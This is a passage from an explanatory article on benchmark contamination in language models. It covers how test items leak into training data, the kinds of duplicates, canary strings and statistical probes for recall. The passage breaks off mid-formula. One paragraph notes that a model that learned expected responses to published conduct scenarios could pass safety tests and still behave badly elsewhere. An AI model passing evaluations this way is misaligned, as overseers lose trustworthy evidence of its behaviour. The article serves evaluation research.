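# Testing whether AI models recall answers or work them out

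## Memorized answers, generalization and contaminated tests

Researchers and companies compare language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A model can get a benchmark question right because the answer was in its training data, or because it can solve questions of that kind. Recall means producing an answer stored from training, without deriving it from the question. Generalization means succeeding on items that were not in the training data. A single score cannot distinguish recall from generalization. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare this to an exam on which two students both score 92%, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having seen the answer key beforehand.

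A problem from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, illustrates the difference between recalling an answer and working it out. A robe needs 2 bolts of blue fiber and half as much white, for a total of 3 bolts, which is the answer. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, hosts a copy of the benchmark with a worked solution next to each question, so any program that collects web text can pick up both. Suppose a tester gives three imaginary models the problem in three forms. One model has stored only the answer, one has stored only the method ("take the number and add half of it"), and one works from the question it is given.

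| Version of the question | Stored answer | Stored method | Works from the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published, with 2 bolts of blue | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| New number: 8 bolts of blue | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| As published, plus "assume the robe needs as much white fiber as blue" | 3 | 3 | 4 |

All three models pass the published version, so the tester learns nothing from it. Changing the number catches the model that stored the answer, but a model that stored the method still passes. Only the added assumption, which overrides part of the original text, catches a model that follows a familiar routine regardless of the last sentence. In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) arrange these three kinds of question on a ladder with rungs called "observe", "mutate" and "imagine". They argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on the first two rungs, because the logic of the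 question has not changed. Failure on the top rung is harder to interpret, since overriding a stated fact usually adds a step to the problem. Any single answer is weak evidence, because a model may make an arithmetic mistake, or someone may already have published a robe problem with 8 bolts.

### How test items get into training

In pretraining, one of several stages of training, a language model goes through an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and predicts each next word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the text's actual continuation more likely. A page with the robe problem and its solution pushes the weights toward "3" after that particular wording, while thousands of pages of other sums push them toward arithmetic in general, and the procedure rewards both in the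 same way.

Post-training comes next. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Anthropic says it trained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, in the same order, with pretraining on large and diverse datasets followed by substantial post-training to make the model a good assistant.

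Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close equivalents in any of this data. *Benchmarking Large Language Models Under Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how growing concern about contamination has been moving the field from static benchmarks to dynamic ones, whose questions change.

Pretraining is the main way test questions get into a model's training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy a new benchmark into code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, which makes it hard to keep out of the next round of web collection. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) notes that blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups also contain the problems. The same paper says contamination can also come from fine-tuning sets with benchmark-like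 questions and answers, or from cheating, where a developer trains on test items to climb a leaderboard.

Test items can also enter training data through reinforcement learning. The makers of the language model Olmo 3 publish its training data, so outsiders can search it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the reinforcement-learning data and found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word. The Olmo team had reported scores on that benchmark and has since corrected the error. Spiesberger and colleagues add that it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo is unusually contaminated. Most companies keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot run the same search.

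### Exact, reworded and semantic duplicates

An exact duplicate is a training text that contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting. One example is a forum post with the robe problem pasted into it.

A reworded duplicate is the same item with surface changes, such as synonyms, a paraphrase or an extra opening line. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic contamination. In their example, the training text contains a request for a Python function that checks whether a number is prime, and the test item adds a line before the same request telling the model that it is a helpful code assistant. They count such cases as contamination, but note that researchers disagree on this because it is hard to tell recall of stored text from reasoning when the wording differs.

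A semantic duplicate is worded differently from the test item, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the item. The simplest duplicates reword the item, while others look nothing like it. One task in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, which means turning a list that contains other lists into a single plain list. Spiesberger and colleagues found a function in Olmo's training data that does this. The benchmark's own solution works through a pile of unfinished lists, while the function in the training data calls itself on every inner list. The two programs share hardly a line, but a model that has learned one can still pass the test for the other.

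Developers try to remove test items from training data, usually by searching for matching strings, but this misses duplicates that are worded differently. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filtering methods on the semantic duplicates they had confirmed, no single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

Anthropic reports in the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that some test questions stayed in the model's training data despite filtering. It had removed documents with five or more exact question-and-answer matches, and documents in which more than 40% of the 20-token sequences overlapped with a test. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) Questions from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, still got through. One of them asks for the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The probability is a fraction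 m/n in lowest terms, and the required answer is m + n. The model miscounted by one in its working and got 27,903/32,768, which would make the answer 60,671. It nevertheless gave the correct answer, 237, which comes from 27,904/32,768, or 109/128 in lowest terms. Recall is the likelier explanation, because Anthropic searched the training data and found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers, though a model that computes more than it writes down could also produce such a mismatch.

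### From recall to derivation

Recall and generalization are two ends of a range. At the recall end, a model answers 3 to the robe problem because it associates the problem's wording with that answer. A little further along, it has stored a method and fills in new numbers. Further still, it combines methods it learned separately. For example, the training data may not contain a robe problem with a price per bolt and a discount after the tenth bolt, even though it contains every part of that problem. At the generalization end, the model works out an answer without having seen any method for it in training.

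There is no clear border between recall and generalization. Some researchers hold what Spiesberger and colleagues call the "approximate retrieval" view, that part of a model's output is a blend of nearby training documents, weighted by their similarity to the question. Spiesberger and colleagues introduce an intermediate category, shallow generalization, for gains that reach unseen items of the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. An example would be a model that trained on half of GSM8K and improved on the other half, but did no better on word problems from elsewhere. Saying that a model "generalizes" is therefore incomplete without saying how far: to new numbers, to new items in the same style, to other tests of the subject, or to a different kind of work.

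Recall is not always a fault. Angulo and colleagues treat prior exposure as contamination only when it lets a model reach its score without using the ability the test is supposed to measure. A quiz on capital cities tests recall, so a model that has memorized the capitals has the ability in question. A benchmark advertised as a measure of diagnostic reasoning is different, because recalling its answers does not show that a model can diagnose new patients.

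Angulo and colleagues write that claims about model performance already inform decisions about patients, defendants and applicants. A model that does well on cases it has memorized may do much worse on the new ones it meets in use. Recall can also mislead safety decisions. On a test of dangerous skills, such as hacking, it can make a model look more dangerous than it is. The error is more worrying on a test of good conduct, because a model that has learned the expected responses to published scenarios can pass and still behave badly in a situation no test covers.

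Some people in the field doubt that this matters much, because developers could bring every common task into the training data, and a model that handles all of them is useful however it does it. Spiesberger and colleagues call the point valid, but reply that developers should then state openly that they are no longer testing on unseen problems. They add that even perfect interpolation between known examples might not amount to handling new ones. The objection is strongest for routine tasks with plenty of examples and weak for rare or novel situations, which are often what safety tests cover. Spiesberger and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake of treating contamination as proof that models' abilities are an illusion. In their view, it only makes benchmark gains partly shallow.

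### Protections that depend on cooperation

Benchmark builders have long tried to keep their tests out of training data. One way is to publish the questions but hide the answers, as the organizers of the language benchmarks GLUE and SuperGLUE did. Researchers then depend on a central evaluator for their scores, which, Chen and colleagues note, makes it difficult to check results independently or study errors in detail. A developer can also still write its own answers to the published questions and train on those.

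Chen and colleagues describe a proposal for stronger protection, in which the builders encrypt the test files so that automated collectors pick up only unreadable text, and add a license that forbids derivative versions. The protection ends if the key leaks, and effectively ends if someone decrypts the questions to run the test and posts them online.

The third device is the marker string, or canary string, a unique sequence of characters that builders put in every file of a benchmark so that developers can find those files and leave them out of training data. The makers of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced one in 2022. Other benchmarks also have markers, but many do not. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists four well-known benchmarks without one: ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU.

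Marker strings help only if developers filter out the texts that contain them. The blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* names several models that can reproduce the BIG-bench string, including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. This shows that texts with the string stayed in the training data, though not necessarily the test questions, since blog posts about evaluation also contain it. According to the post, Google chooses not to filter on the string and instead looks for the text of known benchmarks. The post's author considers this weaker because it misses any benchmark that Google did not think to exclude. A commenter who cites direct knowledge of Gemini disagrees, arguing that matching the text also catches copies that lack the string, but would use both methods. Opus 4.5's ability to reproduce the string is more surprising, because Anthropic says it does filter on marker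 strings.

Even full cooperation would leave gaps. Angulo and colleagues argue that keeping a test set entirely private prevents only what they call direct contamination, in which the item itself, reworded or not, reaches the training data. They describe four other kinds:

- Derivative contamination comes from the material behind the questions. A private genetics test built on published case reports is an example, since the reports are on the web.
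- Temporal contamination arises when a question asks for a prediction and the model's training data already includes the outcome.
- Distributional contamination means that the item is new but its pattern is so common in training that the model can skip the intended reasoning.
- Acquired contamination happens during the test itself, for instance when a model with web access looks up the answer. No training data need be involved, so it falls outside the narrower definition of contamination as a property of training data.

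### Ways to test for recall

Since nobody can guarantee a clean test, researchers also build probes, which are tests where recall and generalization predict different results. Some probes use variants, which are known items with changed numbers, names or assumptions. Others use questions written after the model's training cutoff, the date after which no text entered its training data. A program can also generate new questions from a set of rules, in quantities too large to memorize. Other probes put the necessary facts or rules in the context, meaning all the text the model receives in the current conversation, and arrange them so that stored knowledge is useless or misleading. Detection methods look for signs of exposure in the model's outputs, such as an ability to complete a test question from its first half. To test how reliable these methods are, researchers contaminate a model on purpose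 and check whether the probe detects the contamination.

Several of these designs are dynamic benchmarks, which Chen and colleagues define as a starting dataset D together with a transformation T that produces a new version D_t = T_t(D) each time. The starting dataset may be empty, in which case builders create the questions from scratch. New questions can come from recently published material, fixed rules, a language model that writes or rewrites items, or a mixture of these.

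New questions bring other problems, and Chen and colleagues propose six criteria for judging the benchmarks that use them. Three are largely practical: how much the questions cost to produce, how varied they are, and how easily a person can follow the way they were made. The other three affect what a score means. The answer key has to be correct, and it may not be when a language model writes the questions. Human annotators found about 10% of the items in one such reading test, LatestEval, unfaithful to their source or unanswerable. Separate versions should overlap as little as possible (Chen and colleagues call the overlap "collision"), or training on one version will contaminate the next. Difficulty should also stay constant between versions, because harder questions will lower scores even for a model that never saw either version. Chen and colleagues found no generally accepted way to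 measure difficulty, and concluded that existing dynamic benchmarks do not fully meet their criteria.

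## What a difference in scores can show

Most probes rely on a subtraction. A tester scores a model on the original items, scores it again on variants or new items, and treats the gap as a sign of recall. Two quantities make the reasoning explicit. Let g be the share of items the model can solve without having seen them, and m the share whose answers it recalls. Assume that the two are independent, so that the recalled items are neither easier nor harder for the model than the rest. On the original items, the model gets all the recalled ones right and solves a share g of the others:

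original accuracy = m + (1 − m)g

If recall is no help on the variants, and the variants are as hard as the originals, variant accuracy is simply g. Putting it in place of g and solving for m gives:

m = (original − variant) / (1 − variant)

Suppose a model scores 90% on the originals and 82% on the variants. Then m = 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. The model recalls the answers to 44 of every 100 items but gains only 8 points from doing so, because it could have solved about 36 of those 44 anyway.

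The figure of 44% depends heavily on the independence assumption. The gap directly measures only the share of items that the model got right because of recall and could not have solved otherwise, here 8%. Recalling an item that the model could also have solved doesn't change either score. The same two scores would therefore result if the model recalled only items it couldn't solve, making m 8%, or if it also recalled every item it could solve, making m 90%.

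*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing contaminated items from a test can still leave a wrong score. In the paper's simulations, removing them recovered the clean score when contamination was random. When the contaminated items were mostly hard, removing them left an easier test and a score that was still wrong. When they were mostly easy, the uncorrected score was often close to the truth, since the model would have got those items right anyway.

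### Whether the gap could be chance

With 100 items in each set, treated as independent, the standard error of the 8-point gap (the typical size of its chance variation) is √(0.90 × 0.10/100 + 0.82 × 0.18/100), or about 4.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about −2 to 18 points. The interval includes zero, so the gap could be due to chance.

Pairing each variant with its original can reduce the uncertainty in the gap. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference question by question when two models take the same test, and the same method works for one model on two versions of a test. Suppose the model loses ten items when the wording changes and gains two. The gap is still 8 points, but its standard error falls to about 3.4 and the interval runs from roughly 1 to 15, which excludes zero. The error falls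 because a hard item usually has a hard variant, so differences in difficulty between items cancel out. If results on the two versions were unrelated, the model would lose about 16 items and gain about 8, and pairing would not reduce the standard error.

Testing several variants of each item, or asking each question several times, averages out chance effects from the numbers used or the answers sampled. In an example of Miller's where difficulty is spread evenly, asking every question four times halves the variance of the score, but no amount of repetition can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the score still depends on which questions were chosen. Fifty variants of one item should also not be counted as fifty independent items. The 2,500 questions in the MGSM benchmark, for example, are 250 problems, each in ten languages. Miller found a standard error of 1.62 points for MGSM after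 accounting for this, compared with 0.86 when all the questions were treated as independent.

Such errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. They can also change conclusions. When Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez reanalyzed a well-known set of GSM8K variants in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), they found a significant change in only 8 of 20 models.

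Testing many models creates false alarms too. With twelve clean models and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 46%. *MathConstruct* (2025) compared olympiad problems with reworded versions and found a gap of 4.0 points, give or take 3.6, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The gap was statistically significant on its own, but not after a correction for testing twelve models.

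A tester can also create a gap by choosing items badly. If the tester alters only the items a model got right, the score can't rise, and it will tend to fall because some of those answers were lucky. *Excess Separability* describes a similar problem for detection methods and recommends measuring a detector's accuracy on items that weren't used to fit it.

### Other explanations for a gap

A gap too large to be chance can still have causes other than recall, such as the variants being harder. The GSM8K variants that Długosz and colleagues reanalyzed, for example, had larger numbers than the originals. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) reports a more extreme case from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark of common sense. Models that had not been deliberately contaminated scored about 21 points lower on reworded items,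 as large a drop as in deliberately contaminated models. The wrong endings in HellaSwag are written to mislead, and rewording made the items harder for every model.

Variants can also be ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. If 5% of the new answers are wrong, even a perfect solver loses 5 points. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this when reversing problems. The program hides one number, states the original answer as a fact and asks for the hidden number. The robe problem would become "A robe needs some blue fiber and half as much white, 3 bolts in all. How much blue does it need?" A language model then solves each new problem, and the program discards any that have more than one solution, give away the answer or produce a number other than the hidden one. This catches many bad problems but can miss some when the checking model makes a mistake.

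An unfamiliar format is another possible cause. A model may work out the right answer but lose the point for writing it in the wrong form. In *MatheMagic* (2025), a benchmark that changes the rules of arithmetic, the smallest model made format errors in 61.5% of its answers when the prompt contained no examples. Testers can check for this by scoring format errors separately, or by also giving the original items in the new format.

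Finally, models are sensitive to wording, even on items they have never seen. If the new wording is no harder, this sensitivity alone should turn right answers wrong about as often as it turns wrong answers right. If a model is recalling answers, rewording should mainly turn right answers wrong. This is another reason to count both kinds of change, not only the difference between them.

A reference model, one that has not seen the items, helps separate recall from difficulty. If its score drops 5 points on the variants, the tester can attribute 5 points of the first model's 8-point drop to difficulty and raise that model's variant score from 82% to 87%. The formula then gives m = 0.03/0.13, or about 0.23, roughly half the earlier estimate.

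Subtracting a fixed number of points is crude, because a change that lowers a weak model's score by 5 points may lower a strong one's by 1 or 10. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) instead uses about twenty reference models to estimate the score on the original benchmark that usually goes with a given score on the comparison set. In the paper's example, a model scores 60% on the comparison set, which corresponds to 37% on the original benchmark. It actually scores 72% there, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. The raw gap of 12 points would have understated the inflation, because the original benchmark is the harder of the two. *ConStat* then resamples both the questions and the reference models to measure how much the estimate could vary by chance.

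Xiao and Cheng checked a correction of this kind on models with known exposure. After subtracting the clean starting model's gap, they found an average effect of 18.7 points for models fine-tuned on the test items and −1.2 points for models fine-tuned only on the benchmark's official training questions. This is good evidence that the correction works for small models with heavy exposure. In practice, choosing reference models is difficult because outsiders can seldom prove that a model is clean. Dekoninck and colleagues point out that exposed reference models make the test more conservative, because they raise the score that counts as normal. If every model has been exposed to the benchmark to the same degree, the comparison detects nothing. A reference model also cannot correct for a sensitivity to format or wording that only the tested model has.

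### Why a zero gap does not clear a model

A model may have been exposed to the test items and still show no gap. Under the formula's assumptions, the gap equals m(1 − g), so it shrinks as the model gets better at solving the items. A model that recalls 44% of the answers but can solve 98% of the items has a gap of only 0.9 points. Without pairing, a tester would need about 1,500 items in each set for that gap to reach 1.96 standard errors. Strong models on easy benchmarks are therefore the hardest to check this way, although recall also distorts their scores the least.

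The model's training data may also contain text closer to the variants than to the originals. Xiao and Cheng looked at models fine-tuned on reworded test items and found a corrected gap of −9.1 points, meaning the models did better on the reworded items than on the originals. A tester looking for a positive gap would have passed all of them. Comparing the reworded items with newly written ones exposed the problem, with a gap of 33.4 points.

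For this reason Dekoninck and colleagues distinguish three comparisons. Reworded items show whether a model memorized the wording, new items of the same kind show whether its gains are limited to the test's own questions, and other benchmarks of the same skill show whether it generalizes only shallowly. A model with no gap in one comparison may still have one in the next.

Gains and losses can also cancel out. Zhao and colleagues found models that had nearly the same average on reversed problems as on the originals but solved noticeably different sets of problems. Some models' averages rose. Gemma3-12B, a small model from Google, went from 14.3% to 46.4% on problems from the 2025 AIME competition. An increase that large suggests that reversal made many of those problems easier, which could hide recall on the rest.

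### When a model gives the original answer

An ordinary mistake on a variant is weak evidence of recall, because all the rival explanations predict mistakes too. A wrong answer that matches the original problem's answer is stronger evidence. If the robe needs 8 bolts of blue fiber, the correct total is 12. Counting only the white fiber gives 4, and doubling instead of halving gives 24. No obvious mistake gives 3, the published answer. If 3 makes up half the wrong answers from models that have memorized the problem, and one in a hundred of those from other models, then a wrong answer is fifty times as likely to be 3 when the model has memorized the problem. A harder question or a strange format might increase the number of errors, but wouldn't explain why the wrong answer was 3.

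The argument works only if a model is unlikely to give the original answer without remembering it. If the tester adds "assume the robe needs as much white fiber as blue", a model that overlooks this sentence will arrive at the original answer, 3, without any memory of the problem. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random wrong answer is the original one a third of the time. Zhao and colleagues found that models sometimes gave the original answer to a reversed problem, which they regard as similar to memorization. But a reversed problem states the original answer, so a model could have copied it from there by mistake.

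Testers therefore need to know how often the original answer would turn up by chance. *MatheMagic* gives models examples of arithmetic under changed rules and compares how often their answers would be right under ordinary rules with how often chance would produce such answers. The models gave these answers more often than chance can explain, which shows that they fell back on familiar arithmetic, though not that they had seen any particular test question.

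*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 30 well-known riddles. In one, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and there is no trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. When they got an altered riddle wrong, they had looked for a trick 90.8% of the time. The 100 people who took the same test got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions right, which makes it hard to argue that the altered riddles were simply more difficult.

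To test whether the errors were linked to memorization, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that memorization caused the errors. All the models ran without their extended reasoning modes, which might have helped them avoid some of the mistakes. Even without extended reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to a literal reading on most of the altered riddles.

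The recall formula also assumes that recall neither helps nor hurts accuracy on variants, which is false when there is interference of this kind. Suppose the model gives the old, now wrong, answer whenever it has memorized the original. Variant accuracy is then (1 − m)g, and subtracting it from original accuracy gives m. With scores of 90% on the originals and 82% on the variants, the model would recall 8% of the answers, rather than the 44% the recall formula gives, and could solve about 89% of the items.

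### What should count as generalization

The disagreement is about whether a model is generalizing when it has stored the method and applies it correctly to any number. Nobody in this debate would call repeating "3" for every robe generalization.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it as far as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its starting knowledge and experience. Two models with the same score would then differ in intelligence if one had needed a thousand practice problems and the other ten. Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to its developers as well. A robe problem with fresh numbers may be new to the model even though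 its developer prepared it by training it on thousands of similar problems. Chollet calls success on such a problem local generalization, and contrasts it with handling a broad range of unforeseen tasks.

Outsiders cannot calculate this efficiency for a model whose training data is private. The definition is also disputed. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether intelligence consists only of that.

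Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, holds a strong form of the approximate-retrieval view, in which even apparent reasoning is retrieval. To show how hard it is to tell the two apart, Kambhampati uses the interview question of why manhole covers are round. The question may have tested reasoning when it was first asked, but now it mostly shows who has practiced interview questions. The main evidence comes from planning puzzles. GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 30% of the problems in Blocks World, where the task is to stack blocks in a given order. When Kambhampati's group disguised the names of the objects and actions in its planning tests, performance fell sharply, though the change did not hinder ordinary planning programs.

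The result is good evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar names. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 could not plan at all, since strange names may also make a problem harder to follow. Planning programs are a poor comparison here because they don't use the meaning of names. The experiment also provides no evidence about the much stronger models that came later. The more general claim is hard to test because "approximate retrieval" could describe almost any success unless its supporters say in advance which problems retrieval cannot solve.

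However, memorization can help a system generalize. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) measures how far a system has memorized a training example by comparing how likely it is to label the example correctly after training on all the data and after training on everything except that example. A large difference means that the system could not have worked out the label from the rest of the data. The paper proves that such memorization can be necessary for good performance on new cases. For example, a collection of bird photographs may contain just one picture of a certain species. The picture could be an oddity that will never appear again, or the only example of a type that will make up a small part of future photographs. The system cannot tell which, so it has to memorize both kinds. Each rare type matters little by itself, but there are many of them. In one of the paper's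 calculations, about 17% of the training examples are the only one of their type, and failing to learn them raises the error rate by about 7 percentage points.

The theory is about systems that sort things into categories, and it assumes that learning one example helps with others of the same type. This fits rare diseases or unusual grammar better than exam answers, since remembering "3" does not help with a question about any other robe. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory by proposing that a system can also combine rare things it has memorized to handle new cases.

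Others hold that competence is the reuse of learned methods. People who learned the quadratic formula at school can solve quadratic equations even though they did not derive it. Chollet discusses a similar, old complaint by the writer Pamela McCorduck that whenever a computer managed something difficult, critics said it was not really thinking. Chollet replies that skill at chess is a sign of general intelligence in people, because they need that intelligence to learn the game, but a chess program may not have it. Still, Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal. Similarly, if training on some test items helps with others, Wei and colleagues count the benefit as generalization and do not correct for it in their statistics.

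### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two of the usual checks. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities. A model that is excellent on one mathematics benchmark and mediocre on the rest fails the first check, and contamination is one possible reason.

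Benchmark builders often provide little evidence of this kind. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most readers could not have told whether an 8-point difference was due to chance. Just over half (53.4%) came with evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. Most defined the ability they tested, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, which makes it hard to say whether a memorized method should count. The review is limited because it leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and because reviewers who checked the same papers agreed only moderately.

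Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders test for contamination from the start, keep some items private and check whether the source material is already in common training data. They also warn against choosing questions just because they are convenient. AIME, for example, is an exam taken without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and success on them does not predict success with larger numbers. They judge that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but that contamination probably explains some of the rise in its scores. They are more cautious about treating those scores as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, which the benchmark does not measure separately.

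## Altered versions of known questions

Building a probe by altering a published question takes little work, because someone has already written the question and checked its answer. The meaning of the result depends on what the tester alters. The table applies five kinds of alteration to the robe problem.

| What changes | Altered robe problem | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Making a robe takes two bolts of blue fiber and one-half that quantity of white. What is the total?" | 3 |
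| Answer options | As published, with the choices 2, 4, 6 and "none of the others" | None of the others |
| Names and numbers | "A cape needs 8 bolts of red fiber and half as much green. How many bolts in total?" | 12 |
| An irrelevant addition | As published, plus "one of the blue bolts is a little darker than the other" | 3 |
| The method | "A robe needs 2 bolts of blue fiber, and half of all its fiber is white. How many bolts in total?" | 4 |

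A model that has memorized 3 as the answer to the exact published wording could fail any of these versions. A model that has memorized the method should fail only the last one, because adding half of the blue amount gives 3 when the correct answer is 4.

### Changes of wording

Some researchers treat sensitivity to small edits as a sign of memorization. They reason that a memorized answer depends on the exact text, so a slight edit makes performance drop sharply, while a model that has learned the underlying pattern gets worse gradually. This is called the perturbation sensitivity hypothesis. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) illustrate it with GPT-4o. As they garbled the text, the model's ability to complete a Shakespeare poem fell abruptly, but its ability to complete a recent BBC article declined slowly.

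They then applied the idea to eight open models for writing code, on 19 benchmarks. For tasks described in English, a language model paraphrased each description five times, and the researchers sorted the paraphrases by their distance from the original. For tasks that start from a piece of code, they gave more and more of the variables random names, which doesn't affect what the code does. Each model answered every version three times. If s₀ is the average score on the original and s₁ to s₅ are the scores on the increasingly altered versions, then

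sensitivity = the largest of the five differences sₖ − sₖ₊₁

or the steepest fall from one version to the next.

The clearest result was for StarCoder, whose training data included APPS, a benchmark of programming problems. Its sensitivity on APPS was about 0.8, while most models stayed below 0.4 on most benchmarks of this type. But the measure did not detect that StarCoder had also been trained on CodeContest, a set of competition problems, because its sensitivity there did not stand out.

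Low scores are just as hard to interpret. Researchers have long suspected that Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs, and CVEFixes, a collection of repaired security flaws, have leaked into training data. Yet sensitivity was only 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other repair benchmarks, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have generalized from this material, or that a model that has seen an item very many times may learn to tolerate small edits to it. High sensitivity may also have a cause other than recall, since a model with gaps in its knowledge may handle one phrasing but not another.

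The measure is also biased upward, because it takes the largest of several noisy differences. If every answer either passes or fails, and a model solves a task half the time however it is worded, then with three answers per version, chance alone produces an average sensitivity of about 0.5. A model that always or never solves the task scores zero, so tasks of medium difficulty tend to look memorized. The bias was probably smaller in the actual experiment, which used a setting that makes repeated answers more alike, but it is still a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of exposure.

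### Changes to the answer options

The mildest change to a multiple-choice test is to shuffle the options. This catches a model that has memorized the letter of the right answer, but not one that has memorized its text. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the correct choice. A model can no longer pick the option it associates with the question, and has to rule out all the others.

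They used 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public benchmark covering 57 subjects, and 950 unpublished university-entrance questions from UNED, a Spanish university. On average, the models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the UNED questions. These losses are relative to each model's accuracy on the original questions. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, fell from 89% to 65% on MMLU, a drop of 24 percentage points and a relative loss of 27%.

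The models could not have seen the private questions, yet they lost nearly as much accuracy on them as on MMLU, so contamination is unlikely to explain most of the drop. Exposure to MMLU could at most account for the extra loss on MMLU, and differences between the two exams might explain that too.

The lowest scores show another cause. GPT-3.5-Turbo got only 9% of the altered MMLU questions right. A model that merely lacked the knowledge would get about 25% by guessing among the four options, so GPT-3.5-Turbo must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suspect that models learn in training that "none of the others" is usually wrong. A model can learn this habit without having seen any MMLU questions.

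A small relative loss isn't always a sign of reasoning either. Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the weakest models in the study, lost 27.5% of its score, about as much as o3-mini, but its score fell from only 40% to 29%, which is close to guessing.

The researchers also compared the original questions with professional translations, which models are less likely to have seen. If recall caused the drop in scores, the drop should be larger in the original language. The paper's abstract says that it was, but the average drop was slightly larger in translation. On MMLU it was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish, and on the UNED questions it was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English. The journal version, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the differences between languages minimal. It still reports that scores drop more on public questions than on private ones, and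 describes this as a sign of partial contamination.

### New names and numbers

The best-known study of altered questions is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Apple. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates, replacing the names and numbers with variables. Each template sets a range for every number, plus conditions that keep the answer sensible, such as a whole number of objects. A program filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 questions in 50 sets of 100. The researchers confirmed that the original numbers fit each template and led to the original answer, read ten samples per template, and reviewed any question that fewer than two models got right.

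GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models, most of them small and open, on 100 original questions and on variants with new names and numbers. The paper reports that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than they did on average on the variants. Gemma2-9B, a small model from Google, fell from 87.0% on the originals to an average of 79.1% on the variants. New numbers lowered scores more than new names, which left scores close to the original ones. This could mean that the models relied on remembering the original numbers, or that the new numbers were harder to work with.

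Mirzadeh and colleagues named contamination as one possible cause. They also proposed, more broadly, that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically. This view has been influential. A year later, *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) summarized many studies as showing that language models solve problems only by complex pattern matching.

### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

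In 2026, Długosz and colleagues repeated the experiment on 20 of the 25 models, leaving out OpenAI's four and one that they could not get to run. They used a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that allows some questions to be harder than others:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bV + u

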